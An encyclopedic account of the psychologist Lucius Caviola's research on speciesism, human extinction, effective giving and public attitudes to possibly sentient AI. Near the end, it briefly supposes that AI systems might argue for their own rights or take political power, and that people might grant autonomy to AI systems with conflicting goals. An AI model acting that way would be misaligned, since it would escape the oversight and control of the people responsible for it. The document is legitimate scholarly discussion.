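# Lucius Caviola: career and research, from attitudes to animals to digital minds

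## Basel and Oxford, 2010–2019: why people value animals less than humans

Lucius Caviola is an experimental psychologist who studies whom people care about morally, and why. He finished his doctorate at Oxford in 2019, then worked as a postdoctoral fellow with the psychologist Joshua Greene at Harvard (2019–2023) and as a Senior Research Fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (2023–2025). Since 2025 he has been Assistant Professor in the Social Science of AI at the University of Cambridge. He describes his current focus as AI systems that may have minds. His research began with animals, and his main question was whether a being's mind or its species decides how much people think it matters. He later studied a closely related question about machines.

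Caviola's field, moral psychology, is the empirical study of how people make moral judgments and act on them. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake, and the moral circle is the set of beings to which a person or society gives moral concern. Speciesism means giving beings different moral worth because of their species; philosophers popularised the word in the 1970s as a parallel to racism and sexism. Effective altruism is a philosophy and a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Many people in the movement accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, although some authors also include systems that matter morally for other reasons.

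Caviola took a BSc at the University of Basel, then an MSc and a DPhil (Oxford's PhD) at Oxford. His supervisors were the psychologist Nadira Faber, who published her earliest papers with him under the name Faulmüller, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu. Faber became his most frequent co-author in these years, working with him on the animal studies and, with Stefan Schubert, on a 2019 study of attitudes to human extinction. Two other Oxford colleagues, the psychologist Jim Everett and the philosopher Guy Kahane, collaborated on much of the work.

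At the same time, he co-founded and directed the Effective Altruism Foundation, which grew out of the movement's Swiss branch. It raised money for charities that its staff considered especially cost-effective, partly through a project that asked professional poker players to pledge a share of their winnings. It also ran a research group on how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. The foundation later went into liquidation.

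Caviola's 2019 doctoral thesis, *How we value animals*, covers three projects with a total of 18 studies and 8,218 participants. Its starting hypothesis is that people value animals less than humans primarily because of species membership itself. Caviola built a questionnaire to measure this attitude, ran experiments on the reasons behind it, and then asked when people think it is permissible to harm a few animals or humans to save many.

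### The Speciesism Scale

Questionnaires about animals already existed, but many of their items mixed values with facts. One item was about whether most cosmetics research on animals is "unnecessary and invalid", so people who thought the research was scientifically sound but morally abhorrent had no good answer. Questions about medical testing could also make people seem speciesist when they weren't, because someone who gives animals and humans equal weight might still accept an experiment on a few animals if it would save many lives.

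In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) tried to write items free of both faults. They sent drafts to experts including the philosophers Peter Singer and Oscar Horta, kept 27 statements, and had 1,108 Americans rate their agreement from 1 to 7. Factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, produced two groups, one measuring speciesism and the other ethical vegetarianism. The two correlated at only −.35, so a fair number of people reject speciesism in general terms without concluding that they should stop eating animals.

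After dropping redundant items, the team settled on six. One is "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", and another is that people may do as they please with animals. Three more concern circuses, trade in animals, and medical experiments that nobody would perform on a human. The sixth, which supports basic legal rights for chimpanzees, is scored in reverse. The six-item structure held up in a new sample of 187 people. When 333 people answered the scale twice, four weeks apart, the two sets of scores correlated at .88, which suggests that the attitude is fairly stable.

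Another 242 participants completed the scale and standard measures of prejudice and ideology. Social dominance orientation, in the first row below, is a general preference for hierarchy between groups.

| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | Same, controlling for social dominance orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Social dominance orientation | .42 | – |
| Sexism | .41 | .20 |
| Racism | .32 | .01 |
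| Political conservatism | .25 | .07 |
| Homophobia | .17 | .04 |
| Empathic concern | −.46 | −.31 |

Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism is a prejudice in the psychological sense and that, like other prejudices, it stems from a general acceptance of hierarchy. The right-hand column is consistent with this, since the link with racism disappears once dominance orientation is held constant. But the correlations are modest, and the one with homophobia is no larger than a correlation with open-minded thinking that the team discounts as statistically non-significant. A correlation between two attitudes also can't show whether either is mistaken, because someone with good reasons for thinking humans matter more would score high on the scale too.

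One study tested whether scores on the scale predict behaviour. Ninety-nine students at a British university filled in the scale and then chose which of two organisations to help by writing feedback on its campaign. The 33 who chose the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for chimpanzees, had a mean score of 2.73, compared with 3.31 for the 66 who chose homeless shelters. This difference remained after controlling for empathy, dominance orientation and beliefs about animal minds. At the end, each student could take a snack. Those who took beef jerky or pork crackling scored higher than those who took peanuts or rice crackers (3.47 against 2.98), but this difference was not significant with similar controls (p = .07). The students had just answered the scale, so some may have acted to stay consistent with their answers.

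### Species or mental capacity?

A simpler explanation might be that people rank animals by their intelligence or capacity to suffer, and that species matters only as a rough guide to these traits. If so, "speciesism" would be the wrong name for the attitude.

The first answer to this objection came from a donation study with 140 participants. Each split 100 points between two charities, and the researchers gave away $100 in proportion to the choices. Each charity could spare one individual a day of pain for $10, so the benefit was the same. On average, participants gave 68 points to humans and 32 to animals. When the choice was between dogs and pigs, they gave 69 to dogs and 31 to pigs. In a third comparison, they gave 72 points to humans with severe mental disabilities and 28 to chimpanzees, even though they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent (67 against 54 out of 100) and about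 equally able to suffer.

After accounting for participants' beliefs about intelligence and suffering, Caviola and colleagues found that scale scores explained an extra 17 percentage points of the variation in the choice between humans and animals, and 7 points in each of the other two choices. Beliefs mattered as well, and in the chimpanzee comparison they added 17 points before the score was included. However, a slider rating is a crude measure of what somebody believes about an animal's mind, and any part of the belief that it misses can show up as an effect of speciesism. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because people who already value pigs less may persuade themselves that pigs are unintelligent.

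Later experiments dealt with this by specifying the mental capacities in advance. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) described humans and chimpanzees with "the exact same mental capacities" at a lower and a higher level, and said that all of them could feel pain equally. Participants were asked whether a human or a chimpanzee should get the only dose of a life-saving medicine. Of 250 people, 78% favoured the human when both patients had the higher level. When the human had the lower level and the chimpanzee the higher, 66% favoured the human, 14% favoured the chimpanzee, and the rest thought both choices equally right.

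The preference weakened in a more fanciful version, where some chimpanzees had human or even superhuman abilities. In that version, 53% saved the less able human, which is not reliably more than half, and 29% saved the abler chimpanzee. People therefore do give weight to mental capacity, but unevenly. In the first experiment, 48% favoured the abler of two chimpanzees, but only 32% favoured the abler of two humans.

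Participants may have assumed that an impaired human had some subtler capacity that the description left out. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely because the instructions were so explicit. People might also judge each individual by what is normal for its species, and so give an impaired human the same standing as a typical one. To test this, the team invented extraterrestrial species with higher or lower typical capacities, and most participants still put humans first.

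"Because of species" can mean more than one thing. Many participants thought that every being should favour its own kind, so a non-human should save a fellow non-human. This view resembles putting one's own family first and does not require believing that humans are worth more, though some participants did believe that.

### Two kinds of utilitarian, and ten pigs

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Psychologists had usually measured support for it with sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push one man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five. Kahane, Everett, Caviola and their co-authors argued in 2018 that such dilemmas capture only half of the idea, and devised the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure two dimensions separately. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people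 as a means to a greater good. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's welfare, even when it requires serious personal sacrifice; to measure it, respondents are asked, for example, whether a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save a stranger's life. The work won the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's Daniel M. Wegner Theoretical Innovation Prize.

In a sample of 905 Americans, the two dimensions, acceptance of instrumental harm and impartial beneficence, were nearly uncorrelated (.09). People who accepted instrumental harm scored higher on the Speciesism Scale (.33), while people high in impartial beneficence scored lower (−.27), a difference that a single "utilitarian" score would have obscured.

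Those figures come from *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, a 2020 paper by Caviola, Kahane and colleagues that reports ten studies with 4,662 participants. The title is a phrase from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who discussed the idea without fully endorsing it. On this view, harm to animals may be weighed against its benefits, while humans have deontological protection, a rule against harming them that holds even when harm would do more good. Philosophers often assume that ordinary people hold this view.

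The main test was a dilemma about a vaccine. Some participants read that a virus would kill 100 pigs, and that the only way to save them was to infect 10 healthy pigs, which would otherwise live, to identify the vaccine. Others read the same story about humans, dogs, or another species. All participants rated infecting the 10 from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), and said how many individuals it would have to save to be permissible.

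The mean scores were 4.85 for pigs and 2.85 for humans. Pigs would have scored close to 7 if Nozick's phrase described people correctly, and about the same as humans if animals had the same protection among themselves as humans do. A quarter of participants said that killing the 10 pigs would never be right, however many it saved, while 65% said the same about killing humans. Caviola and colleagues call this pattern "multilevel weighted deontology", meaning that the rule against harm also applies to animals but is weaker for victims people value less.

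A middling average could come from a mixture of strict and permissive people, even if few of them hold a middling rule. When the harm was to chairs and paintings, the mean was still only 5.83 out of 7, presumably partly because people are reluctant to choose the end of a scale. The comparison between humans, animals and objects is therefore better evidence than any single rating.

One of the ten studies measured reluctance to do harm separately from the wish to save more lives, which a sacrificial dilemma alone does not distinguish. It used ordinary dilemmas, where harm saves more lives than it takes, and "congruent" ones, where harm takes more lives than it saves and is wrong by both utilitarian and deontological standards. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a person condemns the harm in the ordinary cases and *p*₂ the probability in the congruent ones. The utilitarian tendency is *U* = *p*₂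 − *p*₁, because someone who wants to save more lives should condemn harm more often when it takes more lives than it saves. The deontological tendency is *D* = *p*₁ / (1 − *U*).

The study computed these for each participant, but its group averages show how the method works. For humans, *p*₁ is about .65 and *p*₂ about .89, which gives *U* = .25 and *D* = .85. For pigs, they are .38 and .71, which gives *U* = .34 and *D* = .57. Most of the change is in *D*. People wanted to save the greater number in both cases, but were much less reluctant to harm pigs to do it. With only 113 participants, the small rise in *U* was not statistically significant.

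The pattern held when the victims and the beneficiaries belonged to different species. Of 142 people, 86% thought it right to kill 10 pigs to save 100 humans, and 80% to save 100 pigs. Half thought it right to kill 10 humans to save 100 humans, and 4% to save 100 pigs. The pattern also appeared in behaviour. Oxford students read about a fictitious plan for a medical experiment that would cause pain to 50 infants or 50 young pigs and help thousands of others of the same kind. Given the chance to write arguments for a campaign against it, 38% did so for the infants and 19% for the pigs.

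In the same paper, participants thought it more acceptable to sacrifice chimpanzees than severely impaired humans, even though they rated the humans as less intelligent. Emotional closeness did not explain the gap either. Participants found it more permissible to sacrifice one of their own dogs to save five others than to do the same with human strangers from a distant country.

The most extreme comparison set happy, highly sensitive puppies against patients in a persistent vegetative state who would never feel anything again. People said they would find it more unpleasant to harm the puppies, but still judged it more permissible (3.80 against 3.10). This doesn't fit well with the team's own psychological model, in which aversion to harm drives moral judgment. Caviola and colleagues accept that something else must also affect the judgment, possibly a special standing that people attach to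 being human. The result is less clear because many participants did not fully believe that the patients could feel nothing. They rated the patients' capacity to suffer at 3.3 on a nine-point scale where 1 meant none at all.

In all of these studies, the researchers account for intelligence, suffering and closeness one at a time, and attribute the remaining preference for humans to species membership. That preference could still partly reflect anything else that distinguishes humans from animals in people's minds, such as appearance or harmfulness. The paper calls its evidence probabilistic and not conclusive, which seems right. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022), a philosophical follow-up, considers whether findings like these could debunk common intuitions about animals by tracing them to sources that do not justify them.

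### Children

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and the psychologist Paul Bloom tested whether people put humans first from an early age, as would be expected if this were a fixed human instinct. The work came after Caviola had left for Harvard. They told 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults about two sinking boats, only one of which they could save. One boat carried humans and the other dogs or pigs, in varying numbers.

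When the choice was between one human and one dog, 35% of the children saved the human, 28% saved the dog and the rest could not decide. Among adults, 85% saved the human. With one human against 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the human. The paper's abstract overstates this last result, reporting that "almost all adults" saved the human. Children valued pigs less than dogs, though most still saved ten pigs over one person. In a second experiment, children said what a man who always does the right thing would do. Their answers were similar, so they were not just naming their favourite animal.

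Children and adults rated the intelligence and sentience of humans, dogs and pigs similarly, so different beliefs about minds probably don't explain the gap. Wilks and Caviola suggest that young people absorb the strong adult view from society, probably in adolescence. This is plausible, but the study included no adolescents and found no trend between the ages of five and nine. The children were also mostly white, urban and English-speaking. In the first experiment, those with regular contact with dogs were less inclined to favour humans, so children on farms might answer differently.

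The boat dilemmas also don't show whether children care less than adults about species or give less weight to the difference in intelligence they perceive. In *Becoming speciesist* (2025), Caviola, Wilks and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving children and adults in the United States and Spain dilemmas about humans and monkeys with varying cognitive capacities.

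## Oxford and Harvard, 2018–2023: charitable giving and human extinction

While Caviola was still working on animals at Oxford, he and a fellow researcher there, Stefan Schubert, began to study how people judge human extinction. The animal experiments were about beings that most people value less than humans. Extinction raises a similar question about how much people value those who don't exist yet, because it would prevent all future generations.

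The starting point was the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to say that the step from peace to the 99% war is greater, since it accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the step from 99% to 100% matters more, because survivors could rebuild civilisation, whereas extinction would end humanity's future.

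### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of this comparison on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.) They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, left the type of catastrophe open, and lowered the 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which was greater, the gap between no catastrophe and 80% or the gap between 80% and 100%. The team counted those who chose the second gap as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

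Let *N* be the number of people alive and *F* the number of future people who will live only if humanity survives. The smaller catastrophe kills 0.8*N*. Extinction kills another 0.2*N* and prevents *F* lives. If all these lives count equally, the second gap is greater whenever *F* exceeds 0.6*N*, but someone who leaves *F* out will judge the first gap greater. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of *F*, which the paper quotes, is 10¹⁶, more than a million times the present population.

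Four other versions changed the scenario. One was about zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people unable to have children but killed nobody. The team expected these two versions to draw attention away from immediate harm. A third kept the deaths but reminded participants that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future. The last described that future as a utopia without wars, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

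| Version | British public (1,251) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People focused on existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and the average agreement that humanity needs to prevent it was 6 out of 7, so indifference doesn't explain the low figures in the first row. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims, and that they overlook the long-term consequences unless somebody points them out. People also care about the quality of the future.

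The evidence that people neglect the long term is good, since a short reminder roughly doubled the share in both countries. The evidence about victims is weaker, because the sterilisation version made no statistically significant difference in the United States (p = .059) and people may care more about zebras as a species than about individual zebras. The utopia version also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the original did not, so some of the increase may come from that sentence.

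The people focused on existential risk came from an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, and only 28 of them answered the key question in its original version. The paper suggests that finding extinction uniquely bad may motivate people to work on preventing it. But many of these respondents had probably encountered the argument for this view through the movement, so their involvement could have led them to the view instead.

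### Counting people who might exist

The number *F* matters only if it is good for additional happy people to exist. Many philosophers deny this. Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that deals with such questions. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, that tested what the public thinks about them. Caviola wrote it with David Althaus of the Center on Long-Term Risk, the psychologist Geoffrey Goodwin, and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen of the Global Priorities Institute.

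In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and judged whether one more person would make it better or worse. On a scale where 4 meant no change, they gave 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one. Participants therefore rejected Narveson's view that adding a happy person is neutral, and judged it about as good as adding an unhappy person was bad. A second experiment found the same symmetry for an empty world and for one with 10 billion people, though the ratings were less extreme for the populated world.

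Another 789 people chose between civilisations that differed only in size. Those who read about happy civilisations preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000 (5.12 out of 7), but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion (3.71). The instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages, but several participants still mentioned crowding in their comments. This result fits poorly with an argument that depends on a huge *F*, but most of *F* comes from how long humanity lasts, and the experiment varied only how many people live at one time.

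Participants also gave suffering more weight than happiness when they judged whole populations. In the first experiment, they said on average that about 76% of people had to be happy for it to be better that a world existed than not. The examples of happiness and suffering were falling in love and being tortured, which are not equally intense. When a later version specified mild experiences of exactly equal strength, the average fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. Intensity therefore probably explained part of the original asymmetry, but some of it remained when the strength was equal.

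Participants cared about a population's average welfare as well as its total. If ten people live at −100 on a happiness scale and an eleventh arrives at −80, the average rises from −100 to about −98, while the total falls from −1,000 to −1,080. Participants preferred additions of this kind, although prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the better total. David Reinstein, who summarised two expert evaluations of the paper for the research-review organisation The Unjournal, called it "a strong start" that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think.

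In "Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism", a 2025 chapter of the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*, Schubert, Caviola, Savulescu and Faber found that people favour their own group less when the beneficiaries live further in the future. *Intertemporal empathy decline*, a paper on how people feel about future suffering, cites work by Schubert and colleagues for the point that people's lower concern for distant strangers and their lower concern for future people do not necessarily compound.

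### Likely, bad and still not the top priority

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that people consider extinction neither very unlikely nor impossible to prevent, two beliefs that could lead them to neglect it even if they think it is bad. The median American in their first survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the Americans, 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk.

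When 251 Americans ranked eight issues for society, human extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely to become the highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

These answers are not very consistent. In the first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority, but 71% said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was to deserve that priority. At least a third of the sample must have given both answers. The wording may explain some of this, because people can agree with a statement about one risk without having to choose it over healthcare.

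Coleman and colleagues compared these views with expected value theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Under this theory, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 100 lives, so it is better than saving one life for certain. A 1% chance of losing about eight billion people counts as 80 million deaths, not including future generations. The team used the theory as a benchmark but acknowledged that there are other approaches to risk.

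Two experiments tested ways to change people's priorities. In one, half of 1,000 participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people, to make the scale of extinction clearer. The median likelihood of extinction they required was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues. In the other, participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Their priorities didn't change either, and their median estimate of the risk was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training.

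Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. But the control groups in two studies, run two months apart, averaged +0.54 and −0.68 on the same scale from −3 (strongly favour other issues) to +3 (strongly favour extinction prevention). Small differences in the questions may therefore matter more than the interventions did. The team also didn't closely measure how much participants care about helping people who are alive now. Someone who cares a lot about this could rank extinction prevention low without any error in reasoning.

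*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025), an independent study with 2,072 participants, found that people allocate too little to the risks that humanity is least likely to survive. Because humanity has to survive every risk, the probabilities multiply. If the chances of surviving two independent risks are 50% and 90%, the overall chance is 45%. Adding ten percentage points to the 50% raises the overall chance to 54%, while adding them to the 90% raises it only to 50%. Caviola lists a 2026 paper on global catastrophic risk in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, written with the marketing researcher Joshua Lewis and six others.

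### Why donors choose less effective charities

At Harvard, Caviola and Joshua Greene studied the gap between how much good people could do and how much they do. Their review with Schubert, *The psychology of (in)effective altruism* (2021), divides the obstacles to effective giving into motivational and epistemic ones. One motivational obstacle is that many donors treat the choice of charity as a matter of personal preference. Another is that feelings for particular people or causes drive much of their giving. The epistemic obstacles include not knowing how widely charities differ in effectiveness and misunderstanding quantitative concepts.

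Information can correct donors' beliefs, but donors often prefer a charity with personal meaning even when they know that another does more good. *Giving Multiplier after 14 months*, the team's account of its project, reports that brief arguments have little or no effect on most people. Caviola described the motive in Harvard Magazine's *Making Charitable Giving More Competent*: "We want to give to charities that are close to our hearts".

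Greene and Caviola therefore looked for a method that would leave this motive in place. In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (Caviola and Greene, 2023), they let donors split a gift between their favourite charity and a highly effective one. They aimed at effectiveness rather than larger gifts because moving a small part of a gift to a better charity can do more good than doubling the gift. Suppose one charity does 100 times as much good per dollar as another, which is less than the "hundreds of times" the paper gives for the best charities. A $100 gift to the ordinary charity produces 100 units of good, and doubling the gift produces 200. Moving just $10 of the original $100 to the better charity produces 1,090 units, 90 from the ordinary charity and 1,000 from the better one.

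In the experiments, participants entered the name and website of their favourite charity. Most then read a short description of the Deworm the World Initiative, which treats children for parasitic worms. When they had to choose one of the two, only 18% chose the effective charity, according to Harvard Gazette's *Nudging donors toward more effective giving* (2023). When they could also split the money equally, most did, and the effective charity received 76% more in total. If everyone gives the same amount, its share rises from $18 to about $32 of every $100.

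People might like a split only because it avoids a hard choice. A second study tested this by describing the other charity as effective, as popular, or in neutral terms. Participants found the bundle with the effective charity most appealing, so they gave some weight to effectiveness.

Matching added a further 55% to effective donations. It supplements a donor's gift at a rate that rises with the share given to the effective charity. Other donors can provide the money, an arrangement Caviola and Greene call micromatching. About a third of donors were willing to contribute to a matching fund, both in two laboratory studies and on the website that followed.

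That website is Giving Multiplier. A donor with $100 might name a local animal shelter as her favourite charity, pick an effective charity from a list of expert recommendations, and give $60 to the shelter and $40 to the other charity. At least $10 has to go to the effective one. According to the EA Forum's *Giving Multiplier* page, the platform adds between 9% and 90%, so the $100 becomes between $109 and $190. She can also give to the matching fund, which pays for other people's supplements. A $100 contribution is enough to supplement about $111 of gifts at the highest rate and about $1,111 at the lowest. Caviola and Greene describe the process as self-sustaining, although the organisation has also had support from Effective Altruism Funds, Founders Pledge and Meta-Charity Funders.

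Giving Multiplier raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months, and the total has since passed $6 million, according to Caviola. He also reports an award from the Gates Foundation for developing the digital giving tools behind it. The amounts raised don't show how much extra good the platform has done, because they include gifts donors would have made anyway. The laboratory comparison is better evidence of a change in behaviour, but there the researchers chose the options and the effective charity.

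### *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*

Schubert and Caviola brought this research together in their 2024 book, *Effective altruism and the human mind*, which is free to read. They argue that people help less effectively than they could because their intuitions, preferences, social norms and mistaken beliefs steer them away from the options with the greatest impact. The second half of the book considers remedies, including information campaigns, incentives such as donation matching, and deeper changes in values.

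Critics can object that "ineffective" assumes a moral standard that many donors don't share. Someone who gives to the hospice that cared for her mother may be expressing gratitude, and may know that the money would save more lives elsewhere. Her gift is ineffective only if everyone's welfare counts equally and donors should do as much good as possible with their money. Among the obstacles the review lists, ignorance of a charity's results is a mistake on almost any view, but treating charity as a personal choice is a mistake only for someone who thinks it should be something else.

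In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene raise a version of this issue when they ask whether a conflict between utilitarianism and moral intuition reveals a problem with the theory or with the intuition. Giving Multiplier's practical answer, according to its team, is to work openly with donors' preferences instead of trying to displace them. The second bundling study supports this approach, because donors who could have ignored effectiveness found it attractive. The study gives less support for calling charities "ineffective", because the claim that the best charities do hundreds of times as much good requires a common measure for benefits as different as treating worms and keeping a local theatre open. A donor can reject that measure without being wrong about any fact.

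## The Global Priorities Institute, 2023–2025: the turn to digital minds

In 2023, Caviola returned from Harvard to Oxford as a Senior Research Fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, a centre where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources. By the time he left for Cambridge in 2025, his research was mainly about machines that might have minds.

Until mid-2024, Caviola's posts on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, were mostly about charitable giving, population ethics and what draws people to effective altruism. A series on AI followed in the first week of July 2024. Caviola wrote about how AI welfare and AI safety interact on 1 July and about disputes over AI rights on 3 July. On 5 July, Bradford Saad, a philosopher who became a close collaborator, posted their work on "takeoff" scenarios, which concern how fast the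 population of digital minds might grow once the first one exists. In his profile on the site, Caviola describes his interest in society's reaction to AI as recent. He had begun working on the subject by May 2024, when he and eight colleagues surveyed AI researchers and the public.

In *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a 2025 PRISM podcast interview, Caviola said he wants to anticipate the debate over AI consciousness and help society avoid serious mistakes in it. He does not defend a theory of consciousness. He defers to surveys of experts on whether machines will be conscious, though his own estimates are slightly lower than the experts'.

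### Three risks

In the July posts, Caviola left open whether AI systems will become sentient (able to feel pleasure and pain) and asked how people will respond if some seem to be. He named three risks: society may treat AI systems as conscious when they are not (over-attribution), it may fail to treat them as conscious when they are (under-attribution), or the dispute may become so confused or polarised that society never makes a proper decision.

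In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) describes the possible harms of over-attributing and under-attributing sentience to AI. People who over-attribute it would devote money and care to systems that cannot benefit, and might restrict useful technology because they thought running it without rest was cruel. They might also oppose safety measures as brainwashing, or grant autonomy to systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Under-attribution could cause suffering on an enormous scale, because companies might run billions or trillions of sentient systems nonstop and alter their memories at will.

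A polarised dispute could do harm whichever side is right about the machines. Caviola told PRISM that a heated debate makes both errors more likely, and could make other problems with AI, such as safety and job losses, harder to deal with. In *Will disagreement about AI rights lead to societal conflict?* (2024), he warns that if the United States gave its AI systems more rights than China gave its own, American development might slow down, and Americans worried about national security would then oppose those rights.

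He expects division partly because the evidence is hard to interpret. When an animal avoids pain, sentience is often the best explanation, since its body and behaviour resemble ours. A chatbot that pleads for mercy may only be imitating what humans write, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the gaming problem. Caviola suggests that experts will therefore look at a system's internal workings, while most people will respond to its face, voice and conversation. Experts may also disagree with each other, because theories of consciousness are multiplying. *The Coming Robot Rights Catastrophe*, published on the Blog of the APA in 2023, had already made a similar argument, calling consensus on AI rights "extremely unlikely" partly because people will keep disagreeing about what makes a system conscious.

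Financial interests and feelings will also divide people. Companies could gain trillions of dollars from owning AI workers, and would lose that value if the workers owned themselves. But people may form strong bonds with AI companions, some of which may ask for rights. In *AI rights will divide us*, an earlier version of the July post, Caviola points out that AI systems are so easy to copy that, if each had a vote, they could soon outnumber human voters. He compares this mixture of morality, money and power with the American Civil War, though he considers a civil war over AI rights very unlikely.

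Caviola himself raises the objection that a serious conflict needs two committed sides, and one of them may never form. Most people may not care about AI systems, much as most care little about factory farming, and the animal rights movement is still comparatively small. Americans have also disagreed strongly about abortion without a destabilising conflict. He replies that an AI system can be a best friend and ask for its own freedom, so its defenders may have stronger convictions than defenders of animals. Attitudes may also have too little time to adjust, since moral change usually takes generations.

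This reply makes a large movement conceivable, but doesn't show that one is likely. The case for expecting disagreement is much stronger than the case for expecting conflict. Disagreement also may not be worse than the alternative, since it would at least keep open the question of whether AI systems matter. If everyone calmly agreed that they don't, there would be no conflict, but any sentient systems could suffer indefinitely, as Caviola acknowledges.

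In June 2026, he noted that a revised version, *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society*, better reflects his current views. In it, he still predicts deep disagreement and lists political polarisation and unstable regulation among the risks.

### What attitudes to animals suggest

Caviola, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo compared AI with animals in a short article, *What will society think about AI consciousness?*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in August 2025. According to a summary by Krawczyk in *Weekly Psych Update*, they expect some of the factors that shape attitudes to animals to shape attitudes to AI. People attribute consciousness more readily to animals with expressive faces, so an AI system with a face and a natural voice may get more sympathy. Roles also affect attitudes. People see dogs as pets and pigs as livestock, though both are intelligent, and they may likewise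 care more about an AI companion than about an AI tool. They may also find an AI system endearing if its abilities are like their own, but threatening if its abilities are superior.

In his July post, Caviola worries that people will treat some AI systems like pets and others like livestock. Customers might pay extra for a happy AI companion, as they do for fair-trade products, while companies neglect the many background systems that customers never interact with. Even the companions might only appear happy.

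His animal experiments suggest that proof of consciousness might not be enough to change attitudes. Participants usually put humans first even when told that a chimpanzee had the same mental capacities. Caviola calls a similar preference for organic over digital beings "substratism" and thinks it could be as persistent as speciesism.

The comparison between animals and AI fails in several places. Most people accept that pigs are conscious and disagree about how much that matters, whereas with AI they also disagree about whether there is any experience. Behaviour is weaker evidence of experience in machines, because developers can train a system to act as if it had feelings. Developers also choose how a system looks and talks, so they control the kinds of cues that guide sympathy for animals. Unlike animals, AI systems might argue for their own rights and take political power, which could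 win them allies but also frighten people. The animal case therefore helps to identify which factors will matter, but it doesn't show whether people will care more or less about AI systems than about animals.

### The expert survey

How urgent all this is depends on how likely digital minds are and how soon they might arrive. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) put these questions to 67 people in February and March 2025. Participants included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 experts in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. The survey took more than an hour, and participants gave numerical estimates and explained them. The report's title page lists Caviola at both Oxford and Cambridge, and Saad at Cambridge.

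Caviola and Saad used the narrower definition of a digital mind, which requires subjective experience, and included simulated brains as well as AI. But they asked participants to consider only systems whose welfare capacity (how much they can be benefited or harmed) is at least roughly that of a typical human. This threshold excluded large populations of barely conscious systems, which would have complicated the answers.

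The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will ever create one. Only eight of the 66 who answered the second question gave a probability below 50%. The median probability that someone creates one by 2025 was only 4.5%, but it rose to 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040, then more slowly to 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100. Medians from different questions don't strictly combine, but a person who held all of these views would think there is about an 81% chance that digital minds will be created if they are possible (73/90), and about an 89% chance that this happens by 2100 if it ever does (65/73).

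Many participants thought digital minds were possible because the brain seems special for how it functions, and a computer could perform the same functions. Some supported this with a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace a conscious brain while its organisation stays the same. They argued that it would be strange if experience faded while thought continued as before. Sceptics replied that experience might require living tissue. The obstacle participants mentioned most often was a catastrophe that prevents anyone from creating a digital mind.

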